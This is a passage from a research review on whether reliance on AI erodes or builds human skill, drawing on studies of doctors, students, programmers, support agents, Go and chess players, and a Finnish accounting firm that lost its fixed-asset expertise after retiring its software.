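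Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published alongside the study, calls the result a reassuring signal but notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. The editorial also mistakenly describes the Polish decline as worst among less experienced doctors, when all the Polish doctors were experienced.

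The 2026 letter on AI-supported polyp detection raises a different worry about the Japanese figures. In the rooms without AI, doctors found more large adenomas and detected invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, a higher adenoma detection rate would no longer mean a more careful examination. A gap that wide could also mean that the two groups of patients were less alike than the matching implied. Either way, the gap concerns what doctors miss while using AI and doesn't undermine the finding about their unaided work.

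### Radiologists and wrong advice

Research on radiologists has mostly dealt with automation bias. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (AuntMinnie, July 2026) describes an experiment in which Taib, Chen and colleagues had ten specialists read breast X-rays without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The 60 test cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader caught 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it.

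Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer pauses per second on the images when the AI had missed the cancer. Taib, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), interprets this as reduced search effort. When the AI wrongly flagged a healthy breast, the readers did better than they had alone, clearing 39% of these cases compared with 21%. The harm came from errors of omission, like the ministry analyst's failure to notice the sanctions risk.

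The experiment was small, and all the readers worked unaided first. They raised fewer alarms the second time in both kinds of case, so part of the change may be that they had become more reluctant in general to call things suspicious. The 39% is also a poor measure of the AI's overall effect on screening, because the researchers deliberately included many cases the AI had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a larger study, published a week later, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection to about the level of breast specialists.

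Still, it seems well established that wrong advice does harm. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported an earlier mammography experiment in which incorrect suggestions impaired radiologists at every level of expertise. But these experiments do not show what happens to a radiologist's skill over time. Taib's readers had little experience with AI and had read the same images well six weeks before, so using AI had not eroded their skill. They searched less thoroughly because a second reader seemed to be checking the images too.

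To detect deskilling, a study would have to test radiologists without AI before and after they had used it for months or years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found it only in the Polish study. The closest evidence in radiology may be an experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), cited by Budzyń and colleagues. Readers detected significantly less on mammograms when they merely expected AI support. This is an effect of expectation, and it could disappear as soon as readers learn that no support is coming.

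### A year among cancer specialists

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied a hospital system as it adopted AI for planning radiation treatment. Treatment planning is more like an analyst's work than spotting polyps is. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to a tumor while sparing the organs around it, several plans may be acceptable, and there is no answer key. The AI drafts a plan, and the staff review and adjust it. Over 12 months, the researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked. The 42 participants were doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (the specialists who draw up the plans).

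The hospital measured 15% faster planning and slightly better plans with the AI, but some staff felt their own skills were declining. "My intuition is rusting," said one senior doctor, who found that they less often sensed at once when a complex plan was wrong. A dosimetrist who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

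The researchers also asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch during a workshop. They managed it, but took longer than they used to. This was the study's only test of unaided performance, and it was small and informal, with no timed result from before the AI for comparison. The rest of the evidence about lost skill is self-reported, and many of the clinicians had regarded AI from the start as a coming replacement for them. The researchers also changed the system partway through, adding a display of which colleague had done what to a plan and why, after staff asked for help judging when to rely on the AI.

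Still, the interviews show a loss of routine practice, which detection rates can't measure. Bainbridge's argument depends on this loss. An observer saw the dosimetrist stop at one or two plans, so she was getting less practice. The study is decent evidence that staff practice less, but weak evidence of how much skill they lose as a result. Some staff saw the risk and tried to counter it themselves. One planned at least one case a week without the AI, and another ran a weekly contest to predict the AI's output, with a free coffee for the closest prediction.

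### How strong the medical case is

The evidence that AI permanently erodes doctors' skill is weak. It consists of one contested before-and-after study and self-reports from staff at one hospital system, while the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no lasting decline. None of the colonoscopy studies included a comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same months. In Poland, such a group would have shown whether the end of screening had lowered everyone's detection rates. Nobody seems to have run a trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then tests all of them unaided, which would answer much of the question.

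A short-term effect is more likely. Doctors who are used to a prompt probably search less actively, and may keep doing so for a while on days when no prompt comes. That would fit the eye-tracking results and the Polish decline, which seems too fast to be forgetting. It would also fit the Norwegian recovery, if performance there had declined in the first place. However, the Japanese doctors moved between rooms for three years without showing this effect.

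Even a temporary effect would matter to a hospital. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist also quoted by the Science Media Centre, worried about doctors who lose their AI suddenly, for example in a cyberattack. They would be in the same position as the Polish doctors on days without AI, and wouldn't have the months that the Norwegians had to readjust. All of these studies followed people who had learned, or at least begun to learn, to do the work without AI, so the studies can't show what would happen to doctors who never had.

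## Do people who learn with AI acquire the skill?

Experiments on school pupils and on programmers picking up a new tool can test for never-skilling, because these people have yet to learn the skill. Lessons are also short and easy to randomize. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) builds on an old distinction in psychology between performance, which is how well someone does during practice, and learning, which is what they can still do afterwards.

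### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practice math in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. One group used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. A second used GPT Tutor, the same model with safeguards, and a control group had only a textbook and notes. On the practice problems, the plain-chatbot group scored 48% higher than the control group and the tutor group 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. The plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

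According to Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine of the business school where some of the researchers work, the tutor had two kinds of safeguards. Teachers had contributed material to it, and it was instructed to give students hints instead of the answer. The teachers' material probably made the help more accurate, which may be why the tutor group did so well during practice. The hints probably removed the harm because students still had to carry out most of the steps, whereas those with the plain chatbot could copy a solution.

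The most likely reason the tutor group didn't beat the control group on the exam is that the tutor helped students finish problems without giving them more practice at the hard part. If a student always gets stuck at the same step and a hint gets her past it, she gets the problem right that day but gets stuck again in the exam. The control students had to tackle that step with a textbook and, whether or not they got past it, learned about as much as the tutor group. The sessions also totaled only six hours, so a small gain could have gone undetected, although that was long enough for the plain chatbot to noticeably harm learning.

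### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured how often people gave up as well as how often they were right. They ran three online randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

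Participants could skip any problem. Since there was no penalty for a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues treated a skip as a decision not to try. The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading-comprehension questions. The table gives the results for the final three problems, when no one had AI.

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
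|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that filter by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 control participants but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the remaining control participants were probably better at fractions than the remaining AI group. The second experiment screened people with a short test beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The reading experiment, which also screened people beforehand, found clear differences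 on both measures.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. The people who asked for hints may have done better because they were more motivated. The 12% of the group who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, though both had worked alone. Those 37 people were unusually able, motivated or lucky. The groups had scored about the same on the screening test, but three easy fractions are a poor measure of motivation.

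These experiments show that people who spend about ten minutes with an AI that gives answers do worse on the next few problems than people who spent that time practicing, but nobody knows whether the effect lasts an hour. The experiments don't demonstrate never-skilling, because the participants had presumably been taught fractions at school.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a setting closer to the workplace. They paid 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete, correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

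The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the total, although the paper gives 17%. The group was not significantly faster, but all its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin attribute their better scores to that.

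The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had done.

| Use of the AI | Programmers | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
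| Had it write code and also explain it (two variants) | 5 | 68% and 86% | 24 |

Programmers without AI averaged about 65%, according to a chart in a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the study. The programmers who asked only about concepts therefore learned about as much as those without AI. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their errors took the longest and learned the least, so time spent on a task is a poor guide to learning if the AI diagnoses the errors. These groups are tiny, though, and the programmers chose their own methods. Someone who already understood this kind of programming would find it easier to ask a good conceptual question.

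In an older trial, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with Codex, an early code generator, later did as well without it as beginners who had never had it. They did slightly better a week later, though that difference could be chance. The training also required them to modify code by hand after the tasks in which they could generate it, so they got some of the practice that Shen and Tamkin's delegators skipped.

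### AI built to teach

The most impressive favorable result comes from a Harvard physics course, where Kestin, Miller and their co-authors randomized the order in which students took two lessons, one in a classroom and one with an AI tutor built for the course. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that the tutor roughly doubled what students learned, measured by a test immediately after the lesson. The classroom was a demanding comparison. Miller told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught," and it used active learning, in which students work on problems together before the lecturer explains.

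According to The Hechinger Report, Kestin gave the tutor, which worked with one student at a time, the same activities and feedback notes he had planned for the class, and told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The trial covered only two lessons and tested students immediately, so it can't show how much they remembered at the end of the course. Still, it is good evidence that learning with AI need not be worse than learning without it.

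In a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned whole grades of struggling math students to practice on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and gave hints instead of answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included math software without an AI tutor.

Students in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year. For a student who took part for the whole second year, the estimate is 0.14, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Khan Academy emphasizes the larger figure, which measures a benefit over rival software, but the gain was about what earlier research would predict for the same practice without AI.

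Khanmigo may have added little because students seldom used it. Almost all of them tried it, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Students asked a mathematical question or gave a step of reasoning in 14.5% of their messages. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk." In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but students wrote to it no more than before.

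In another trial, Oreopoulos and co-authors gave 6,997 students in 20 schools the same practice software, some with an AI tutor and others without one, which isolates the effect of the AI. Walker, Fesler and colleagues report in a November 2026 Stanford review that the AI slowed students down, so they completed fewer questions, and did not improve their overall learning, as measured by a later test.

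### Fifty-two studies

Walker and colleagues drew on a repository of 1,686 papers about AI in education and found 52 that could support conclusions about cause and effect, 42 of them about students. Many of the others only described how people use AI. In the review, using AI to understand material appears better for learning than using it to produce work, though neither helps consistently.

Some studies are encouraging. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students whose teachers used an AI guide in half of their math lessons for eight weeks gained 0.26 standard deviations more than students with standard lessons. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject, and those with AI knew more about it both immediately and a week later. Students who had mostly asked the AI for explanations kept more of their gains than those who had mostly asked for drafts,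 but they had chosen how to use it, so other differences between the students may explain the result.

Other results are closer to Bastani and colleagues' warning. Barcaui had 85 Brazilian business students prepare a presentation, some with ChatGPT and some without. The ChatGPT group spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the others, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. They may have done worse only because they studied for less time, but that should still concern employers, who usually buy AI to save time.

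In the largest study, which was observational, Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed 3.2 million interactions with a math website before and after the release of ChatGPT. They compared text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which are not. After the release, older students spent less time on the text problems when nobody was supervising them. Under supervision, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The researchers did not observe anyone using a chatbot, but it is hard to think of another reason why students' work on the two kinds of problem would diverge at that time.

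Walker and colleagues found no study that could show whether gains from AI last beyond the short term. Many of the studies are preprints, and most of the newer ones took place in universities.

### Why effort matters

When a student works out a step herself, she has to recall what she knows, choose what applies and check whether it worked. She will have to do the same things when she works without help, so she is practicing the skill itself. When she reads a finished solution, she only has to recognize that it makes sense, which is much easier. Similarly, the ministry's recruit who reads an AI's warning about a supplier's hidden debts learns about that supplier but gets little practice at finding hidden debts.

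Difficulty alone doesn't help students learn. A student who is stuck for an hour may learn nothing, and in one trial in the Stanford review, students who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better than students whose chatbot made them work through hints first. Some teachers use "productive failure," in which students attempt a problem before learning how to solve it. *DIY productive failure*, a study of a large biology course, found very few studies that had compared this method with well-run active learning, so it is unclear how much struggle is best. The learner has to put effort into the part of the task she needs to master and find out whether she got it right.

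Fluent answers can also make learners overrate their understanding, which gives them less reason to keep studying. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the Turkish students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, including the strongest students. In an English trial in the Stanford review, 344 students aged 14 and 15 studied two texts. Those who took notes understood and remembered more than those who used only a chatbot, yet the students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

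Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of, which may be why they give up. They add that quick answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary work starts to feel slow. Both ideas are plausible, but their experiments didn't test either one.

Learners sometimes judge their own learning accurately. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who had used AI rated their learning lower than those who hadn't, and they had in fact learned less. But the programmers gave these ratings after the quiz, which had just shown them what they didn't know.

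### What this implies for junior staff

Shen and Tamkin's study is the most relevant to work, but most of its participants were not juniors. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, and only four had less than four years' experience, so it provides little evidence about people in their first job. The AI users scored lower on average at every level of experience, which suggests that even people who know their trade can learn a new part of it badly when they use AI.

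The evidence on actual juniors is mostly self-reported. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the junior software developers interviewed thought they learned less deeply through AI than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something and now asked only about things like business rules and overall design. That could be a better use of seniors' time, but it also means seniors see less of how juniors think.

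Most of the trials lasted between a few minutes and a semester, while a junior analyst has years to learn. She might learn less from each assessment but see three times as many. Similarly, in a trial by Lehmann and colleagues included in the Stanford review, students who learned to program with a chatbot covered more topics but understood them less well, and the overall effect on learning was close to zero. Participants in these experiments also had little reason to care about the skill. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, whereas a junior analyst's career depends on getting better. But she also has deadlines, and people take shortcuts even when told not to. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

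The models are also out of date. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, and even GPT-5 is no longer current. A better model can explain more clearly and make fewer mistakes, which should help someone who uses it as a tutor. But it can also complete more of the job from a single request. Shen and Tamkin expect that tools will harm learning more if they need fewer questions from the user, because some of their programmers had to think hard about the task to decide what to ask.

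It is fairly well established that a newcomer who lets an AI do a piece of work learns less than she would by doing it herself. She can probably avoid much of the loss by attempting the work first and asking for explanations. Whether she would be a worse analyst after five years is unknown. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that the data companies collect on AI use can't settle this, because they record how people use the skills they already have, not whether they are forming new ones. To find out, a ministry would have to give some of its recruits a supplier's accounts to examine without AI and see what they found.

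## Can working with AI make practitioners better on their own?

Most of the ministry's analysts already know how to assess a supplier, but they might still learn something from an AI advisor and keep that skill when they work without it. The Japanese endoscopists may have done so when their unaided detection improved. The best evidence comes from a customer-support operation whose AI sometimes crashed, and from professional Go, where the rules forbid AI during matches.

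### When the support software crashed

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large seller of business software. A system built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. With it, they resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth got no more productive, and their customers became slightly less satisfied. After two months in the job, agents with the AI performed as well as agents without it did after more than six.

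Those gains might have depended entirely on having the tool. To find out, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages, when the AI's suggestions unexpectedly stopped for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours. They compared the length of chats during outages with the length of chats before the agents first used the AI.

Chats were about 10% to 15% shorter than before when the system was working, and about 15% to 25% shorter during outages. Agents who lost the system after one month were not much faster than they had been before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely in their first month, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

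The growth over time suggests that the agents were learning. In training the system, the developers had given extra weight to chats by the company's best agents, who tend to ask more questions before proposing a solution. An agent who tries this a few hundred times and sees customers respond well could easily keep doing it after the suggestions stop.

However, outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. Taken literally, the estimates imply that agents were faster without the AI than with it, which probably reflects chance or easier questions during the outages. Agents also chose whether to follow the suggestions, so those who did may have been quicker learners anyway.

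The analysis also measured only speed, because the data did not show whether each chat had solved the customer's problem. Chats can get shorter without solving more problems. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI shortened chats and raised customer ratings but did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days. The outage result is therefore decent evidence that the agents kept a faster way of working, but it doesn't show that they had become better at solving problems.

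### Go after AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Programs stronger than any human became publicly available in 2017, and professionals began training with them. Players can't use these programs in official matches, so each match tests how well they play unaided. Archives also hold the moves from matches played years before the programs existed.

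Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analyzed 749,190 moves that 1,241 professionals made between 2015 and 2019. For each of a player's first 15 moves in a game, a superhuman program called Leela Zero estimated the player's chance of winning after the move actually played, $h_n$, and after the best move the program could find, $a_n$. The quality of play is then the average gap between the two:

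$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{n=1}^{15}(a_n - h_n).$$

Before 2017, professional players gave up an average of 2.47 percentage points in their chance of winning with each move. Afterwards, this average loss shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%. Serious errors, which reduced a player's chance of winning by at least ten points, fell by a third. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, perhaps because they used the AI programs more. The weakest professionals improved slightly more than the strongest.

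The younger players also won more often, by about 2.4 percentage points after adjustment for other factors. This indicates that their better grades reflect stronger play, and not just imitation of the programs they trained with, which are similar to the one that graded them.

Choi and colleagues had no group of players without access to AI. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, found such a group in South Korea, where young men must serve in the military. Professionals who were in the army when the programs came out had little chance to study them, and their play did not improve. Other Korean professionals improved by about 0.28 points per move relative to the soldiers. Military service alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, had not fallen measurably behind. This is strong evidence that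 access to AI caused the improvement.

The players barely improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, when they could see only the moves it had played. They improved after October 2017, when they could run Leela Zero and see its candidate moves, its predicted continuations, and how any alternative would change the chance of winning. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. But the new programs also let players review their own games and find their mistakes, so the benefit may have come from that feedback instead.

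### Did the players understand or memorize?

Most of the Go players' improvement came early in the game, where they could improve by memorizing the AI's openings. In Choi and colleagues' data, younger players gained more than older ones, but the difference is three-quarters smaller when measured over the first 180 moves instead of the first 30. The Korean professionals did not visibly improve between moves 51 and 140, although they trailed the AI most during part of that stretch.

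In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested the memorization explanation on 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. Move quality had changed little for 66 years before it rose sharply. If players had only memorized the AI's favorite moves, the moves that differed from the AI's choice should not have improved, but these moves, about 60% of the total, improved too. So did players' replies when an opponent had just departed from the AI's preferred line, as well as moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game in the database by move 21.

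The players also became better at inventing moves. Before 2016, a move that started a sequence nobody had played before was on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than a familiar move. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.1 points.

These tests show that players did more than recite whole openings, but they don't rule out memorization of smaller patterns. A pattern of stones in one corner can recur in games that differ everywhere else, so a player in a new position may still remember what to do in that corner. The tests also counted a move as the player's own if it differed from the top choice of one program, KataGo, although the player might have learned it from another program. The professionals most likely memorized a good deal and also got better at judging early positions.

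It is less clear that professionals got better at the complicated fights that follow. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examined professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another. Professionals now keep more of these interdependent fights going at once than they did before AlphaGo. But they still make more errors as the fights accumulate, while the error rates of AI programs seem to stay low. The measure captures style more than skill, since beginners score higher on it than professionals. It also started rising around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. AI may have encouraged players to enter harder positions without making them equally good at playing those positions.

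### Chess players and their engines

Chess players have trained with computers for much longer. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games to study the chess computers of the 1970s and 1980s. They could compare players in Western Europe, who had access to these machines from 1977, with Soviet players, who had access only from 1989. The computers helped players improve by standing in for scarce human opponents, but according to Choi and colleagues' summary of the study, only players weaker than the machines benefited. Gaessler and Piezunka consider the computers an imperfect substitute for human partners because the machines did not make the odd mistakes that people make. An auditor who trained only on an AI's examples might similarly be unprepared for the peculiar ways people hide things if the examples did not include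 them.

Chess players can have an engine grade every move of a finished game, but they don't necessarily learn from it. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) followed 52,000 people on Lichess, a free chess site, through up to 50 games each against computer opponents and measured the accuracy of their moves. People who had reviewed more of their losses with the engine played better afterwards, and people who had reviewed more of their wins played worse. But players were more likely to review a win (a 21% chance) than a loss (11%).

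Once Riedl and Bogert adjusted for motivation, even the benefit of reviewing losses disappeared. They concluded that motivated players would have improved just as much by other means. That conclusion is uncertain, because the adjustment depends partly on when a player first tried the review feature, and a motivated player probably tries it sooner. Players also took less than two months on average to play 50 games, which is a short time to get better at chess. But the result shows that an apparent benefit of AI feedback can come from the kind of person who seeks it.

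Stronger Lichess players seemed to gain more from each review, whereas in Go and customer support the weaker practitioners gained more. These findings may be compatible. Even a weak Go professional is an expert, and the support agents received sentences they could use at once, but a weak amateur who learns that her move was a mistake may not know why. Lichess players who used the engine more also settled on a narrower range of openings. A similar narrowing could be a problem for an institution that relies on its staff to disagree.

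### What a policy analyst is missing

Bilalić (2024) points out in *Computers and chess masters* that successful learning normally requires immediate feedback. A support agent sees the customer's reply within the same chat, and a Go professional knows who won by the end of the game. Both also kept working without AI. Go players played every match without it. The support system normally offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents adopted only 38% of its suggestions, so they kept writing their own replies.

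The Go professionals and support agents also had a financial reason to improve. Go professionals compete for prize money, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical support agent's pay. But the agents' bonuses rewarded results achieved with the AI, so any skill they gained at working without it was a by-product.

No study varied these conditions one at a time, so we can only guess at their relative importance. The Korean players' slow start suggests that people's ability to check their own work matters. The Lichess players had quick feedback and played without the engine, yet Riedl and Bogert could not attribute any average gain to the feedback, which suggests that motivation matters too.

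A policy analyst may have none of the three. If she clears a supplier, a hidden weakness may take eight years to surface. If she advises against one and the minister agrees, she will never find out whether it would have been reliable. A regulator has the same problem with every license it refuses. An auditor who signs off on misleading accounts may hear nothing unless the company fails or someone reopens the file. All of them could sometimes work without the AI, but only if their institutions allow the extra hours. And a minister's office that prefers the AI-assisted assessments gives an analyst little reason to get good at writing them alone.

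Parts of these jobs do provide quick feedback. The analyst can find out within a day whether a subsidiary exists, and within a few months whether a shipment arrived when she predicted. With an AI's help, she could plausibly get better at checking facts and making short-term forecasts. She gets no such feedback on her judgment about whether a foreign owner will still be trustworthy in ten years.

Go players roughly let the AI's opinion stand in for the missing outcome, and they can trust the program's evaluations because it beats everyone. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than the professionals. An AI advisor may well be better than the analyst at assessing suppliers, but nobody can confirm this where outcomes never arrive, so if she learns to agree with the advisor, she may be learning its mistakes.

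### How to tell whether an institution has rebuilt a skill

Even the encouraging studies do not show people recovering a skill they had lost. The Go professionals and support agents improved, but no one had found that their skills had declined beforehand. In the imaginary ministry, Unit C's unaided score fell from 70 to 45 after the AI arrived, so its analysts would have to show that they could regain the skill they had lost.

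A study of whether working with AI improves analysts' own skills would need to test them without AI before and after they worked with the advisor in a new way, and again several months later to see whether any improvement lasted. A similar group that kept working as before would need to take the same tests, because scores can also rise as people get used to being tested. The test cases should be unfamiliar to the analysts but old enough that the outcome is known. Experts who don't know who wrote each assessment should grade its substance, not how quickly it was written or whether it agrees with the AI.

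Someone would also have to supervise the tests. In 2020, a 13-year-old Go professional secretly used an AI program in an online match and later confessed. Shin, Kim and Kim calculated that she lost about 1.0 percentage point of win probability per move in that match, compared with 2.4 in her others. Without her confession, the result might have been mistaken for a remarkable improvement in her own play.

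A single unit may also be too small to measure recovery precisely. Suppose Unit C's twelve analysts write 100 unaided assessments at each stage, and the number of acceptable ones rises from 45 to 65. The margin of error on that 20-point recovery is plus or minus about 14 points, and somewhat more if a few analysts account for most of the change. Several units would probably have to run the test together.

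The colonoscopy studies from Poland, Norway and Japan come closest to this design because they measured unaided work over time, but they had no such comparison group and did not start with doctors who had lost skill. It is unclear whether any ministry, regulator or public audit office has run such a test.

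## How does an organization, as distinct from its staff, lose a skill?

Few institutions test their staff without the AI, but one accounting firm did so by accident. In 2015 it retired a program that had handled one of its accountants' harder tasks for years, and they struggled to do the task themselves. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the events in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. The researchers had planned to ask about automation in general and discovered the loss by chance during their first interviews.

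### Seven years of correct tax reports

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, is Finnish, has almost 1,000 employees and keeps the books for other companies. The task was accounting for fixed assets, such as the buildings, machines and vehicles that a company uses for years. Each year the company deducts part of an asset's cost as depreciation, but the amount in its accounts can differ from the amount on its tax return. An accountant has to track the difference from year to year, because an old mismatch is hard to trace. The tax rules offered little practical guidance, so accountants learned the task by doing it.

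In 2008 AccComp bought a program that took over most of this work. The accountant entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program produced a report that looked like the official tax form, along with answers to questions the tax office might ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. The tax office had often queried the firm's reports, but now it rarely did. "You didn't have to think about anything at all," said Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm. The program followed fixed rules and was more predictable than a modern AI advisor. But the accountants were in much the same position as the ministry's analysts, because they were still legally responsible for the reports.

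In 2015 the managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that had no special functions for fixed assets. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, describes the changeover. The accountants could not specify exactly what the new system needed to do because they did not know everything the old one had done. The firm left out what it considered a "luxury feature," which turned out to be the step that allocated the depreciation differences, and nobody did that step by hand. Clients and the tax office eventually asked why the balance sheets did not match, and AccComp had to pay the old program's vendor to trace the error.

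AccComp still had a unit head who was highly proficient in fixed-asset accounting, but she was surprised to find that her accountants weren't. When she asked one of them where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report. The organization had lost the skill because the people assigned to the work lacked it and the head of the unit didn't know.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm, and only four had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Nobody had tested the accountants before or after, so the study relies on the memories of people who had liked the old program and wanted its functions back. The missing allocations are better evidence than anyone's opinion of their own skill, although a careless software change could cause such an error even in a skilled team. One of the accountants had never done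 the task without the program, so hers was a case of never-skilling.

### Why the safeguards failed

AccComp had taken precautions. The program could display the logic behind its calculations, and the vendor offered training. The firm also appointed one accountant as "key user," who attended outside courses and then taught the others.

The accountants rarely opened the program's explanations. People look for an explanation when an answer puzzles them, and the program's answers caused no trouble. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations even encouraged reliance on the program, because the accountants knew they could look up the reasoning if they needed it.

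Appointing a key user concentrated the knowledge in one person. The firm encouraged the other accountants to attend outside training but did not require it, and nobody assessed their skills. Amy, who had joined around the time the firm introduced the software, recalled tuning out during internal sessions because the software already did what the trainer was describing. The key user disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, when the firm most needed that knowledge.

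Both safeguards made knowledge available without giving anyone a reason to use it. An accountant could attend every session and still never work out a difficult depreciation by hand. Bainbridge's warning about classroom teaching without practical exercises applied here too.

### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with feedback loops. An accountant with a burdensome task can do it attentively, which is slow at first but gets easier as her skill grows, or she can leave it to the program, which makes her work easier immediately. If the program keeps getting it right, she becomes complacent and gradually gives up the habits that maintained her skill.

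| Habit | Why it came to seem unnecessary | What the accountants did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Staying aware of each step | The program did the calculations itself | Accepted figures without knowing how it had reached them |
| Keeping their knowledge current | The vendor built in every change in the law | Paid little attention in training |
| Checking the output | The reports drew few complaints | Filed the reports unexamined and pasted the program's answers into replies to the tax office |

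As her skill declines, doing the task by hand becomes harder, so she relies on the program even more. A second loop involves the managers. The program saves time, so the firm gets more done with the same staff. The managers, who might have interrupted the first loop, are reassured by these results and don't enforce training, which lets the accountants pay still less attention.

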